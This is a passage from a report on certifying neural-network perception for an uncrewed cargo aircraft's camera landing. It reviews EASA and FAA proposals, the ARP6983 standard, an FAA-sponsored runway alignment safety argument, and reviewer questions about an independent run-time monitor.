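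The proposal would make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones in some circumstances, but it exempts aircraft arriving at or departing from an airport. A drone landing at an airport could therefore have to avoid aircraft that its ADS-B receiver cannot detect. If it used a camera and a neural network to find them, the applicant would have to assure a second perception function and could not use a broadcast to confirm its detections.

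EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rules set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was awaiting EASA's responses. A second proposal will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

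The cargo aircraft may not fit the first proposal, because no remote pilot can intervene during its landing. EASA calls such systems Level 3, or advanced automation. In June 2026, it extended its concept paper on AI to cover Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A concept paper can guide discussions with EASA, but it is not a rule.

*FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June agreement between the two authorities to harmonise approval pathways for advanced aviation and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck technology. The announced commitments did not mention machine learning or run-time assurance, so an applicant seeking approval from both authorities should not assume that one will accept the other's issue paper.

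The main industry standard for learned functions will be ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has existed since 2019 and had published a statement of concerns and a set of definitions by August 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting that month, lists the standard as work in progress with a target of June 2026. An applicant who wants to use the standard should confirm that a final edition exists and that the authority has recognised it.

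ARP6983 covers the development and assurance of systems that use machine learning, while F3269 covers the components that bound the behavior of a function without such assurance. An applicant could use both, following ARP6983 to produce evidence for the network if the authority does not accept the bounding claim alone.

### A runway example from FAA-sponsored research

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety argument for a task similar to the camera landing. In its hypothetical system, neural networks estimate an aircraft's sideways position and heading after touchdown, and a flight management system uses the estimates to steer the aircraft towards the centreline. The FAA sponsored the work, but the paper states that it is not FAA policy.

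The argument uses three *overarching properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that does not fit existing guidance. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what the stakeholders want. *Correctness* means that the implementation meets the specification. *Innocuity*, the hardest of the three to show for a network, means that anything in the implementation beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

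Each network has an input filter that rejects images unlike its training data, but the network can still be wrong on an image that passes the filter. Paul and colleagues conclude that a single perception unit cannot catch such an error because it has no information beyond its training data. They therefore use three units, each with its own camera, and the flight management system compares their outputs. The system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

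This is a useful precedent for the argument that protection has to come from outside the network, but comparing the three networks is too weak a check for the cargo aircraft. None of the published requirements says that the networks must differ. If all three had learned from the same images, they could agree on a wrong line. Two could also agree on a wrong line while the third was right, and the requirement as worded would not require an alarm. At ten cycles a second, even a successful detection would take a second, and the cargo aircraft could drift 2 m in that time.

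The example also has no recovery function. Because the aircraft is already on the runway, Paul and colleagues rate the loss of all steering data as catastrophic, as they do wrong data. An input filter that rejected every image would therefore replace one catastrophic condition with another. They present the three-unit design only as a simple illustration and leave open how to detect network failures robustly during operation.

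The sample network shows why that question matters. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images from four conditions. Its average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night, even though a quarter of the training images were night scenes. Because all three units would operate in the same darkness, their errors could increase at the same time.

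### Research flights and approvals

Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* describes joint research by the FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean that included flights of a neural landing guidance system. The research is meant to help shape certification requirements. Neither this research, Collins's taxiing demonstration, nor the German drone flights with image monitors amounted to approval for service.

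The roadmap does contain one example of machine learning in an accepted aviation standard. ACAS X, the newest family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, uses risk models that developers produced with machine learning. Unlike the cargo aircraft's network, ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre from data about other aircraft's positions and does not interpret images. It therefore gives no precedent for an unassured estimate of the aircraft's own position.

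The FAA also mentions avionics projects it is handling through issue papers, without naming the applicants or the functions. The roadmap, EASA's SAIL IV document and the report by Paul and colleagues identify no approved aircraft on which a learned perception function flies behind a run-time monitor, and no case of an authority accepting a monitor that depends on the network it checks. A confidential project could be further along, but an applicant cannot cite it as a precedent.

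### Questions about the monitor's inputs

Because there is no public precedent, the reviewer will probably go through the monitor's inputs one at a time. Most of the questions follow from what EASA asks at SAIL IV or what the FAA wants to learn about run-time assurance. The answers below are for the cargo aircraft that uses corrected satellite navigation as its independent source.

| Question | Basis | Answer the applicant should be able to support |
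|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor share data with the network? | EASA, common input data | Its position and starting values come from satellite and inertial sensors, and no camera output can reset them |
| Do they share a computer or power supply? | EASA, common hardware and power | They run on separate computers, and losing either supply triggers a go-around |
| What conditions could defeat both? | EASA, hazards of the operation | Tests cover the weather in which the network fails, and the flight manual prohibits any condition that also disables the source |
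| Is the monitor's model correct? | FAA | The 5 m threshold follows from worst-case delays, a drift of at most 2 m/s and a source error of at most 1.5 m |
| Why not land with the backup? | FAA | A go-around cannot land the aircraft, and flight data show that the source is too unsteady for steering |
| How would anyone know that the monitor had failed? | EASA, hidden failures | A test before each flight feeds it a false offset of more than 5 m and checks that it selects the go-around |

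The reviewer may ask for the first answer as a diagram that traces each input to a physical sensor. A label such as "navigation data" is not enough, because navigation software might combine the satellite position with the network's offset. If it does, the monitor has to take the satellite position before the two are combined.

Sending a false offset straight to the monitor tests the comparison and the switch but not the receiver, its antenna or the input manager. The aircraft could check those on the ground by measuring its position at a surveyed parking spot. That check would reveal a wrong antenna position or a constant error in the runway coordinates, either of which could make even a fully independent monitor check the aircraft against the wrong line.
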